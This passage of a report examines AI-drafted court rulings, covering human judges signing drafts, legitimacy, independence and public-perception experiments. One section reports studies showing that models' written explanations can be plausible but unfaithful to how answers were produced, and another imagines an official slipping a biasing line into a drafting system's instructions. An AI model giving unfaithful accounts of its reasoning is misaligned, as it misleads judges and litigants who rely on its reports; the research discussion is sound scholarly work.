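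The judge experiments partly support her view. In the accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer every time, even under the looser, more debatable legal standard and without being told which theory to follow. Consistent answers don't prove certainty, since a judge who is 60 per cent sure could also give the same answer every time. But someone reading a single draft can't tell whether the answer is 60 or 99 per cent certain unless the draft makes that clear.

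A court could have the system write the best ruling for each side, identify the point on which they divide, and describe how bad each ruling would be if it were wrong. In the flight case, knock-on delays would then appear as a question at the top of the first page instead of in a single sentence. Cox similarly suggests that judges use LLMs to find conflicting principles and flaws in their own reasoning. She warns that a chatbot's flattery could make judges overconfident, and that the exercise might waste time instead of saving it. Wasted time would be a serious drawback for a court with a long queue.

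Her robot also has no judge above it, whereas under AI-first drafting the judge may supply the doubt that the system lacks. Given a draft that rules for the defendant in the second case, the judge can ask what would follow if the rival theory were correct, and refuse to sign. This is a real advantage over a machine that decides alone. But a draft based on the favoured theory may dismiss the rival or leave it out, so the judge has to consider it independently. A fluent draft may also make the answer look easy in the cases where doubt matters most.

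A judge who is still evenly torn might adopt the draft. By Cox's reasoning about the coin, that seems rational enough in a single case. Over many cases, though, a coin would favour each side about half the time, while drafts from one system might favour the same side every time. The rulings would be more consistent, but the drafts would settle a question of principle for the whole court while each judge thought they were only breaking a tie.

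### A right that doesn't depend on results

So far this report has treated the human judge as a means to good decisions. Someone could instead hold that people have a basic right to a human decision, even if the results are worse. Many people think of voting this way. A committee of experts might choose better governments than voters do, but that would not entitle it to take away anyone's vote. In law, an American defendant can likewise insist on a jury without showing that juries find facts more accurately than judges. Huq remarks that if this right stops a judge from replacing the jury, it would seem even more clearly to stop a machine from doing so.

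A basic right would also explain a pattern that puzzles Lobel (2024) in *Automation Rights*. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite good evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If only results mattered, high stakes would be a reason to use whichever decision-maker made fewer mistakes. The insistence makes more sense if people believe someone should have to take responsibility for sending another person to prison. It could also come from distrust of new technology, or from fear that a machine's decision will be badly wrong by a standard the machine doesn't apply, as in Cox's second case.

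Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state. To answer him, defenders of a basic right to a human decision need to explain why it matters, not just call the right basic. Their explanation needn't be about results, but it would probably have to rest on understanding, or on equality and accountability between the judge and the judged.

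They also have to accept the extra mistakes and delays that the right would cause. In the earlier example of an overloaded court, judges decide 600 of 1,000 claims a year and get 5 per cent of them wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI system could decide all 1,000 and get only 2 per cent wrong. If the court kept its human judges, 30 of the 600 claims would go wrong instead of 12, and the other 400 people would still be waiting at the end of the year. The system would have decided 392 of those 400 claims correctly. More judges would shorten the queue but would not prevent the 18 extra mistakes.

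Communities sometimes accept such harms. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that residents had pressured the city to do so, and that the people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents may have had good reasons to want people in charge, but some households presumably kept bad pipes for longer as a result, including some that had never objected to the tool.

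In court, too, a human decision can harm someone who didn't ask for one. If the airline insists on a human judge, the passenger has to wait. The harm could be far worse in a criminal case, where a jury might convict an innocent defendant whom the machine would have acquitted. Having had a human decision would be little comfort to that defendant, and the right to one would be hard to justify to them if they were not allowed to give it up.

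A more moderate view is that the right is basic but has limits. Someone might accept a 5 per cent error rate from judges when a machine could achieve 2 per cent, but reject a rate of 20 per cent. This view is easier to defend, but it requires deciding how many extra wrong rulings to accept in exchange for human decisions, and for a 400-euro claim the answer may be none. In the relocation case nobody can work out that number, because people disagree about which rulings are wrong, so parents who insist on a judge can be sure only that they will wait longer.

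## Must reasons come from someone who understands them?

A litigant who insists on a human judge, even if that means worse results, may want reasons from someone who has understood the case. An AI draft already contains reasons, and they are good ones if the system is competent. Whether those reasons are enough depends on what a court's written reasons are for.

### What written reasons do

The losing side learns from written reasons why it lost. If the airline in the flight case reads that it must plan for late crews, it can hire spare ones, and it hardly matters to the airline who thought of the reason. But losers also want to know that somebody considered their side. The philosopher John Tasioulas points out in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that reasons give litigants some assurance that the court engaged with their arguments. A paragraph answering the airline's letter gives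 that assurance only if somebody read the letter, and the airline may not accept that software processing it counts as reading.

Reasons also make appeals possible. An appeal court can check whether a precedent exists and whether the argument follows, without knowing who wrote the reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, counts reasoning as appropriate if it rests on the facts and applies the relevant articles to them. The study ranks such reasoning above a correct prediction of the court's decision, because a "wrong" prediction may reflect real ambiguity. A text can meet this standard whoever wrote it. But an appeal court can't tell from the text alone whether something else produced the result. In an example from Cox, a judge decides cases by what he thinks of people's clothes. If he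 writes up each case impeccably, the appeal court won't see how he decided, which is the best ground for appeal.

Judges test a decision by writing out the reasons for it. If an opinion "won't write", as Cox puts it, the judge has to reconsider the case. An LLM will write a fluent opinion for almost any result, so having it draft the opinion weakens this check, even if the judge decides the result first and the finished text is sound.

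Finally, other airlines read the ruling and plan their crews accordingly. They are guided mostly by its words, as people are by those of a statute, which can guide them even though the legislators who passed it had many different motives. But the guidance is reliable only if courts decide later cases by those words. If something else produced the result, the next passenger with the same story may lose for a reason the ruling doesn't mention.

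A sound text is therefore valuable whoever wrote it, but Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, wants more than that. In *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process*, Sharp (2025) retells a quarrel between King James I and the judge Edward Coke over who should decide a land dispute. The king said that the law was founded on reason, and that he had reason as well as the judges. Coke replied that such cases needed the "artificiall reason" of the law, which takes long study and experience. Sharp infers that Coke would have expected a judge to decide justly and to give "her actual reasons". An LLM is in almost the opposite position to the king, because it has trained on more law than any judge could read in a lifetime but has no experience of everyday events such as signing a lease or missing a flight.

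### Tom's ten shillings

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would lack something essential even if it never made a mistake. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the stock market by tracking particles, without any notion of buying or selling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of these Martians a judge. It uses the positions of particles to predict what ink a human judge's printer would have put on the page, and issues that as its ruling.

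His second judge, a "syntax monster", is always right, like the first. It uses patterns in earlier texts and in the parties' papers to predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written.

Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have ruled this way. The monster can only answer that certain characters tend to follow certain others. Tom wanted to know why he *ought* to pay, and neither answer addresses that. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away with a chuckle.

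The monster could do other jobs without this problem. An economist's market forecast already rests on correlations, and a newspaper could print the monster's prediction of its critic's next book review, because nobody requires a review to have a particular basis. But people expect a judge to have decided a case for reasons that are at least meant to justify the result. "There is a rule that says so" is enough to meet this very low standard, even if the rule is foolish and the judge applies it mechanically.

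Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that the monster's result does not rest on the words of its ruling. He is willing to grant that the monster understands every word, so his argument does not rely on machines being unconscious or unable to understand language. On his view, understanding the reasons is not enough, and the decider must also have decided because of them.

One reply is that the monster's ruling contains a full set of legal reasons, which Tom can read. Volokh takes roughly this position, since he asks only that an AI judge give reasons supporting its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a bystander could also write a justification for the Martian's ruling afterwards, but this wouldn't change what the ruling was based on.

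Ebrahimi Afrouzi also argues that the basis for a decision matters because, in many cases, several results are defensible and none is right in advance. The relocation case is probably one of these. The court's answer is then right partly because of the process that produced it, and he thinks we can better defend a process based on reasons than one based on correlations. This argument has some force for the relocation case, but it comes close to assuming what he needs to prove. Someone who prefers a fast, well-tested system can also defend that process, and he has to show that deciding by reasons matters more than speed and testing.

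He admits that juries are a harder case for him because they give no reasons. He suggests that perhaps only questions of law need a normative basis, while correlations are enough for questions of fact. He would then have to accept AI jurors, which he thinks may not be a terrible outcome. In the flight case, software could establish when the storm ended and when the crew arrived, but not whether a knock-on delay excuses the airline.

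### Is an LLM a syntax monster?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that his argument covers all data-driven AI, present and future, because such systems only predict what people would regard as correct. That description is now too narrow, because developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. A model can learn from this without copying anybody's answer. He could reply that the model has still only learned which outputs tend to earn the reward.

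A better reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi is that a judge's brain also works by physical processes that have nothing to do with law. He answers that the judge's reasoning takes place at the higher level of conscious thought. But something like legal reasoning might also arise at a higher level from an LLM's statistics. He rejects this because he thinks mental phenomena can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the electrical activity in its circuits. This is a strong claim about minds, yet he presents his argument as neutral on how brains work.

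Suppose the law gave passengers compensation only after six hours instead of three, and the system then ruled against the passenger who landed five hours late. The rule would clearly be affecting the result. The Martian's ruling would change too, since a human judge would also have ruled differently, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi can insist that responding to a rule is not the same as deciding because of it. But Tom could never detect that distinction in any ruling, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs an argument other than his thought experiment to show why it matters.

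### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas supplies part of that case with a passage from Plato's *Laws*, in which an Athenian describes two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor mostly treats slaves. He hurries from one to the next, neither giving nor listening to explanations, and prescribes what trial and error has taught him, "with all the arrogance of a tyrant". The free doctor treats free people. He studies the illness, learns from the patient and the patient's friends, explains what he has found, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

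Both doctors might prescribe the same medicine, and both patients might recover. Tasioulas thinks the free patient still has something the other lacks, because he was a partner in his own cure. We also care about how people reach decisions in other parts of life. People have reason to choose their own life partners, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's methods to machine learning. The comparison fits LLMs a little less well, because the slave doctor's most obvious fault is that he explains nothing, while an LLM can explain at length. An LLM is more like a third doctor, who prescribes by trial and error and then explains the disease well. Tasioulas objects to this doctor too, calling a justification that played no part in producing the decision a kind of "fool's gold". If the legal reasons did not bring about the result,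 the result may agree with the law only by coincidence.

His other objections would apply even if they did. A human judge can commit herself to following the law and to a particular ruling, and the parties can hold her answerable for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value even to a litigant who loses and believes the judge was wrong. The people who design and adopt an AI system are answerable too, but for the system in general, not for its effect on the father in the relocation case. Tasioulas also values the reciprocity between parties who try to guide their conduct by the law and a judge with the same capacity who tries to apply it to them.

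Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. He thinks the offenders have noticed something of value, though their preference alone can't show how valuable it is.

Tasioulas doesn't claim that it always outweighs speed or accuracy, and he expects the answer to vary with the area of law and the resources available. A passenger who has waited three years for 400 euros might happily accept the equivalent of the slave doctor. He also objects to replacing judges, not to giving them drafts. A judge who approves a draft can still listen, explain and answer for the result if she does more than sign it.

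### Do models give the reasons that produced their answers?

Whether the reasons an LLM gives are genuine is partly an empirical question. Researchers distinguish a *faithful* explanation, which accurately reflects how a model reached its answer, from a *plausible* one, which merely sounds reasonable (*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, 2026). Tasioulas gives the example of an image classifier that usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the picture. Explaining its answer by describing the wolf's jaw would have been plausible but completely unfaithful.

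Sharp says that asking an AI system to justify its answer starts new computations, which may have nothing to do with those that produced the answer. This is a fair warning to a judge who asks a chatbot to explain a ruling it has already written. It applies less well to a tool that writes its analysis before its conclusion, since an LLM produces each word partly from the words before it, so the analysis can affect the conclusion. But the analysis does not necessarily determine the conclusion. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* describes earlier experiments showing that features planted in a question can bias a model's written reasoning. The paper also found that a change of framing altered models' reports about their own internal states, while the states themselves stayed fixed.

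Other recent results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a model's behaviour in other cases when they saw its explanation of one answer. Explanations improved the predictions for every main model in the study, so they carried real information about what drove the models' answers. However, even for the best models, they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

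*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a different test. A model explained its answer by making a small edit to the input that should change the answer, and the researchers checked whether the edit worked. The pass rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Old claims about unfaithful models would soon be outdated if that trend held everywhere, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear benefit from size once a model was past a modest level of ability.

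Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether models' explanations come from genuine introspection, and on whether existing tests suit them at all. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so if an answer changes after an edit, the edit may not be the cause.

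A court could run such tests on its own drafts. In the flight case, it could move the end of the storm from 14:10 to late evening, run the system twenty times, and see whether the order to pay disappears. It could then change the passenger's surname and check that the result stays the same. This would be good evidence that the result depends on the facts in the ruling and not on irrelevant details. Such tests are much harder to run in the relocation case, because nobody agrees on how much the result should change if, say, the mother had cancelled two more visits.

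### Judges' reasons are not always the real ones

Humans, too, often give explanations that don't reflect how they reached a decision. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran revisited, the defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but no judge mentioned sympathy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges have no real reasons either, this discredits courts and doesn't support using machines. But society needs some way of settling disputes, so if neither judges nor machines decided for the reasons they gave, it would make sense to choose between them on speed and accuracy.

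Tasioulas's better answer is that a human judge can at least live up to the ideal. We can hope that a judge will decide for good reasons and say what they were, and we can criticise one who doesn't.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* takes up a further dispute about whether a legal explanation must report the decider's real motives. Both sides agree that it should offer justifications, not a description of what happened in someone's brain. The justification is usually more useful to the airline's lawyers, but the motive becomes important when they suspect that the judge had a reason the judge could not acceptably state in public.

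Cox's objection is more surprising because it applies to judges who are honest and know why they decided as they did. She says people who demand explanations from machines want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Her judge who is unsure which theory is right, and rationally tosses a coin, can't give one. Because the coin toss may seem far-fetched, Cox offers another example. In the case of the cyclist whom Turner's hack injured, suppose the judge breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss. Admitting this would make the ruling wrong under either theory. Under one, it would imply that people may use a cyclist's body to save others if the cyclist has good insurance. Under the other, it would distort a simple rule that gives Turner a complete defence.

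Easy cases still have some of this problem. If every theory of judging that a judge finds plausible leads to the same result, the opinion won't reveal which one the judge follows. Litigants may find out only in a later case where the theories lead to different results, just as a developer may discover only later that a model had learned the wrong goal.

If Cox is right, nobody can prefer human judges simply because they give aligned explanations and machines don't. But she does not argue that alignment is worthless or that machines achieve it. Her judge also meets Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low standard, because the tie-breaker only chooses between two rulings that the judge seriously believes the law may require. And Cox acknowledges that if opinions don't fully reveal how judges decide, the judges' character may matter more. That could favour humans, if we are better at assessing a person's character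 than a machine's dispositions.

### Three judges sign the same draft

Suppose three judges each receive the same draft in the flight case. Its only sentence on the knock-on delay is "The late arrival of a crew is within the airline's control." All three sign the draft unchanged.

The first judge opens the log and sees that a storm made the crew late. She asks herself whether a storm can excuse an airline when it delays a flight only indirectly, and concludes that it can't, because airlines know that storms disrupt their schedules and can keep crews in reserve. The sentence now states her own view, so her ruling is sincere. It doesn't matter much that she first read it in a draft. A student who has followed a proof in a textbook likewise knows why the theorem is true, though someone else wrote the proof.

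Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a fresh review by a human judge might supply the missing basis, but says the review would make the AI's decision redundant. This seems wrong for a draft, because following a good argument usually takes less time than constructing one, and somebody still has to write the two pages. The harder problem is that a judge may think she agrees with a sentence when she only finds it well written. She could check by asking what fact would have changed the result. If she can't think of one, she probably hasn't adopted the reason yet.

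The second judge agrees with the result but not with the sentence justifying it. He thinks a knock-on delay can excuse an airline, but that this airline had all afternoon to bring in another crew. A month later, a similar delay happens at a small island airport that no spare crew could have reached. By his reasoning the airline should win, but the ruling he signed implies that it should lose. The airline may therefore give up a claim it could have defended. If it appeals against the first ruling, it will be attacking a reason he never held. Unlike Cox's uncertain judge, who couldn't reveal the real grounds without making the ruling wrong, the second judge could have given his real reason by rewriting one sentence.

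The third judge signs without reading the file. The legal argument is as good as in the first judge's ruling, and the airline can appeal against it in the same way. But the draft says "The court has considered the airline's letter", which was true when the first judge signed it and is now false. A flight ruling may have one or two sentences like this. In the relocation case they would make up much of the ruling, because "the court finds the mother truthful" and "the father's bond with his daughter weighs heavily" are partly reports of what a judge did. If nobody assessed the mother or weighed the bond, the ruling gives a false account of how the case was decided, even if its conclusion is sensible.

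The third judge's ruling can also affect people outside the case. Sharp worries that AI-written judgments will become training data for later systems, turning the law into "a closed loop of recycled data". A system that drafts next year's flight rulings may treat this one as evidence of what judges think about late crews, even though the judge who signed it never thought about the question.

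## Does a court's authority depend on a human deciding?

The three judges who signed the same flight-case draft gave it very different amounts of attention, but all three rulings oblige the airline to pay. If the airline refuses, officials can seize the money without having to check whether the judge read the file. Even a badly reasoned ruling binds the parties until a higher court overturns it, so a court's authority must come from something other than the quality of its reasons.

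A court's authority is usually called its legitimacy, which has two senses. Normative legitimacy is a court's right to bind people, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. A court can have one without the other. For example, a dictator's court may be popular with people who have heard only praise of it, or a properly constituted court may lose the public's trust after one unpopular ruling. The two are still connected in practice. Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, argues that people comply with court orders only if there is "a sufficient well of respect for the judicial process" (Niall (2025), in *AI and the Judicial System*). Surveys can measure how much people respect courts, but they can't measure how much respect courts deserve.

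### Appointment to office

A sitting judge can bind the airline because she holds an office the law gave her, so a retired judge who reaches the same answer at home cannot. Niall adds that courts reflect a community's values through the judges it appoints. On this account, a decision that a judge signs has the same authority whether an AI or a law clerk drafted it. American clerks typically write first drafts for appeal judges, while Australian judges, in Niall's experience, write their own and have an associate do research and proofread. American rulings are not generally considered less binding as a result.

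But this argument doesn't require the office-holder to be human. A parliament could pass a law making an AI system's rulings on delayed flights binding. Paar (2026) thinks that accommodating AI judges would take "a radical reconceptualization" of the judiciary's role in democratic societies. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, argues that enthusiasts for algorithmic judges would replace adjudication instead of improving it. Both may be right about the size of the change, but legislatures sometimes replace institutions, so an opponent has to show what would be lost. Lucy answers that algorithms can't achieve most of the virtues of human judging in hard appeals, but this objection largely doesn't apply to rulings on delayed flights.

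The people who appoint judges consider candidates' learning, honesty and temperament. If judges then adopt nearly every draft unchanged, the court's choice of software matters most to litigants, even though nobody has appointed the software to decide cases.

Niall calls using AI to draft a complete judgment "an abdication of duty", because many judges work out what they think while writing. That is a serious criticism of the judge, but it doesn't show that the ruling lacks authority. If neglect of duty cancelled a ruling, every losing party could decide for itself whether the judge had tried hard enough.

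### Someone to answer for the ruling

Judges are also answerable for their decisions. The losing side can appeal, a commission can discipline the judge, and anyone can criticise the published reasons. Niall quotes Frank Kitto, a former judge of Australia's highest court, who thought that exposing a judge's reasoning to public view was "a powerful protection against any tendency to judicial autocracy". All of this still applies when a judge signs an AI draft, which is an advantage over having no judge, because a model has no career or reputation to lose. A court can correct a faulty system, but the father in the relocation case may also want a person to answer for a mistake about his daughter.

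Holding the judge responsible is less fair and less useful when she had little influence on the ruling. If a court allows her ten minutes per draft and she misses the question about the late crew, people will blame her for a mistake that the court's managers made likely. Also, no one answers for a mistake that a shared system repeats. If the system applies the rule on knock-on delays wrongly, fifty judges may each have to defend their own twenty rulings, while the people who chose and configured it are outside judicial discipline. A court could make a named official responsible for the system and publish its error rates, but it would have to set this up separately, because a judge's signature on a ruling doesn't make anyone responsible for the system.

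It is also unclear what judges should tell the parties about using AI. Niall points out that a judge doesn't have to tell them what she asked her associate to do. He leaves open whether AI is more like an associate or outside help in deciding the case. One difference is that an associate works for the judge, whereas a commercial model belongs to a company with its own interests.

### Independence from ministers and suppliers

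Judges usually have secure terms and salaries so that a government can't punish them for ruling against it. Suppose a passenger's dispute is with the tax office instead of an airline, and the justice ministry runs the drafting system. An official could add one line to the system's instructions so that drafts give the tax office the benefit of the doubt. To get the same result from fifty judges, the ministry would have to pressure each of them, and at least one would probably complain.

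According to Botsford in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, Robert Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, said at a public event in 2026 that some leaders try to eliminate independent courts by influencing appointments. A leader who controlled the software that drafts decisions could pursue the same goal less visibly.

Reed was also concerned that AI belongs to "a small number of companies collected in one country only", which makes it hard to regulate. The part about one country isn't quite true, because China has large AI developers too, but a British court may well depend on a foreign supplier. That supplier could change the model without warning, or raise the price once judges can't manage without it. The supplier could also be a party to a case. A judge who owned shares in a company would normally have to step aside from a lawsuit against it, and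 the same concern seems to apply if the company's own model drafts the ruling, even if nobody can find favouritism in the text.

Niall also worries about secrecy, since outsiders can't properly criticise a decision if the supplier keeps the algorithms behind it confidential. He thinks a system that recommends a sentence goes beyond informing the judge and exercises the judge's discretion, and that relying on it could threaten judicial independence.

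A judge who signs AI drafts is still personally independent and can refuse a slanted one. But she reads one draft at a time, and a slight bias towards the tax office may be visible only across hundreds of cases. Other safeguards would work better. The court could control the system's instructions, fix the version of the model, record every change, swap the parties' roles in test cases, and avoid using the tool in the supplier's lawsuits. Since none of these safeguards depends on a human deciding, independence is mostly an argument for buying and running the software carefully. Although legal databases don't propose who should win, courts already rely on private ones without obviously losing their independence.

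### Judges who could be judged

One ground of a court's authority, role-reversibility, does seem to require a human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) define it as the idea that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts a driver today could be the defendant next year, and knowing this gives the decision what they call a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic. Role-reversibility also makes judgement a kind of self-rule, because members of the community apply its law to one another. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude, not entirely seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A model that drafts a ruling on where a girl should live isn't liable to judgement in this way, because it can't lose a child to someone else's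 ruling.

Their main example is the criminal jury, and the idea fits professional judges less well. A judge may well be a delayed passenger or a divorced parent, but is unlikely to face eviction or a drug-dealing charge. A defender of the idea could reply that being subject to the same law is enough, however small the risk. This reading makes the requirement easy to meet, but it does less to protect a defendant whose life the judge can hardly imagine.

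Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who invented the syntax monster, does not support AI judges, but he rejects the role-reversibility objection to them. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. AI judges might therefore not need it, even if human judges do. Suppose the aim is to stop judges from imposing on others what they would never accept themselves. An AI system has no class, career or family to favour, and the legislators who adopt it must live under its rulings. This wouldn't satisfy someone who values self-rule for its own sake, since those legislators take no part in the individual decisions.

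Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that the case for human judgement would survive even if machines produced better results by every measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A system can draft a shorter sentence for a remorseful defendant, so they presumably mean that leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from someone who might one day need it. A defendant may value that, though his sentence would be the same length either way. The argument is also mainly about criminal cases. In the flight case, leniency towards the airline would be at the passenger's expense.

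If a court's authority requires a decision-maker who can herself be judged, an AI draft signed by a human judge formally meets that requirement. But the judge's own vulnerability to judgement can influence the ruling only if she thinks about the person in front of her. If she approves a sentencing draft after ninety seconds, it is hard to see how that vulnerability has affected the sentence.

### Fairer results and a less human law

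Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, said in an August 2026 lecture that he had lain awake fearing AI might one day produce fairer and more predictable results than human judges. Most judges who criticise AI expect it to decide badly. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Quinlan thinks the law grew out of shared human experience, including qualia, the philosophers' term for what experiences feel like to the person who has them. He fears that the law could become "unrecognisable to us" and inhumane if it were cut off from that experience.

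To illustrate this, Quinlan had asked the AI model Claude to rewrite a Victorian poem about mortality in the style of the singer Nick Cave. The result alluded to the death of Cave's son. Quinlan said the allusion would border on offensive if Claude were not a computer program, because it used a personal tragedy with no sense of what tragedy feels like.

The father in the relocation case might react similarly to a draft that says "the court recognises how painful this will be". If the judge who signs it has thought about his loss, the words are sincere. This is a good reason to have a human closely involved in such cases, but it doesn't explain how the law could become inhumane while its results became fairer. A prisoner who received a fairer sentence from a machine would need a strong reason to want the old system back. Quinlan's argument is more convincing as a long-term prediction. Judges'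 experience now helps shape what the law treats as cruel or reasonable, and if they stop deciding cases, those standards might slowly stop reflecting the lives of the people they govern.

### "An independent and impartial tribunal"

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal". The English judge Geoffrey Vos has suggested that a machine probably can't or shouldn't count as one, because it is a function of its training and cannot have human emotions. Niall, who reports this view, considers the question open under a similar guarantee in Victoria's human rights charter. He has doubts of his own, because AI works by prediction and tends towards the average, while a judge must consider what is unique about each case.

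Article 6 doesn't mention humans, but nobody had reason to specify a human judge when the first states signed the Convention in 1950. Impartiality ordinarily means not favouring either side, and it isn't obvious that emotions help with that. Human judges are also shaped by their training. Vos's argument is stronger if a fair hearing requires someone who can grasp what the parties stand to lose, but that requirement has little to do with independence. Article 6 also requires the hearing to take place "within a reasonable time", which counts against any court that refuses useful help and keeps people waiting for years.

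*Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* considers the argument that AI should replace judges because judges are biased and inscrutable. It responds that AI could undermine basic elements of a fair trial under Article 6. This response relies heavily on the claim that AI would make procedures seem less fair, which needs to be tested by experiment.

A fair hearing also limits what a court may do with an AI draft. Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, has described AI as an "existential" threat to the judiciary. Niall takes this to mean that judges should reconsider what courts are for, not that courts are about to disappear. According to Neilson, Gageler has also called AI "artificial reasoning on stilts". He made a more helpful remark in 2019, before chatbots arrived, when he wrote that a judge arbitrates between parties who assert different versions of the truth rather than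 pursuing ultimate truth independently.

Niall infers that a system that searches the file for legal issues could be quick and correct and still depart from the judge's proper role. In the flight case, the passenger may not think to argue that the airline should have had a spare crew. If the system finds this argument and the judge signs the draft, the airline loses on a point it never had a chance to answer. The judge could avoid this by first asking both sides about the argument, which would take perhaps another week.

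When a judge signs an AI draft, the tribunal is still the judge, who was appointed by law and has no stake in the result. That seems to satisfy the wording of Article 6. But if she signed whatever the airline's lawyers sent her, the passenger could fairly complain that no impartial tribunal had decided his claim. An AI draft doesn't come from one of the parties, so the legal complaint would be much weaker, but part of the moral complaint remains. The law protects judges from pressure so that their own view of a case can decide it, and that protection does little for the passenger if the judge never forms a view.

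### Do people accept defeat less readily from a machine?

Jonathan Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, wrote that people won't accept "adverse decisions which seem to come from a machine" as readily as those from a human being, according to Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Reed asked an audience of students to imagine that AI had decided a dispute over a child against them, and he suspected that they would not trust the legal process.

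*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) is the best-known test of this idea. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man called John Smith. In each story, he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human decided in half the stories and an algorithm in the other half, and both were described as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was "interpretable", meaning that anyone could trace how much each factor had mattered.

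Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and an interpretable decision added 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. This time a hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30.

Those two gains together are about as large as the gap. An algorithm that holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision would seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But a human judge who did both would still seem fairer, because hearings and interpretability helped humans and algorithms by similar amounts. An LLM draft gives reasons, but it wouldn't automatically count as interpretable in this sense, because the story described a flowchart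 that anyone could rerun with different facts.

The gap did not differ significantly between the three stories, even though prison was at stake in one and a camera in another. The researchers estimated that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 per cent, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12 per cent, and doubts about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, though, much of the gap might close once people had good evidence that a system was accurate.

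Sumption is therefore partly right. People think a loss is less fair when a machine decides, but the difference is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were judging a stranger's loss, and most of them could not yet have used a modern chatbot. Someone who has just lost a real case might react more strongly, but a person who considers a decision unfair might still obey it.

### When a judge has the last word

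The experiments closest to AI drafting add a human who makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's, but human review eliminated this gap, even when the scrutiny was minimal. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants also rated AI judges as less fair but viewed joint human–AI decisions much like human ones. The experiment had only 264 participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference between the two.

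Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) got a less reassuring result in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They gave 1,800 Americans a story about bail or sentencing in which the judge used only their own expertise, combined it with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants also picked words to describe what they had read, and the researchers scored each positive word as 1 and each negative word as −1.

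| Average rating | Judge alone | Judge with AI tool | Judge relying fully on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fair procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Here the judge lost legitimacy by consulting the tool at all, though only 0.08 points. The first two scales consisted largely of statements about judges in general, such as "Judges are fair and impartial", which one story is unlikely to change much. The words were about the story itself, and they show a much larger drop when the judge relied fully on AI. That judge still made the decision, so a human's formal involvement doesn't reassure people who know the human contributed nothing. Newer experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that even a cursory review reassures most people.

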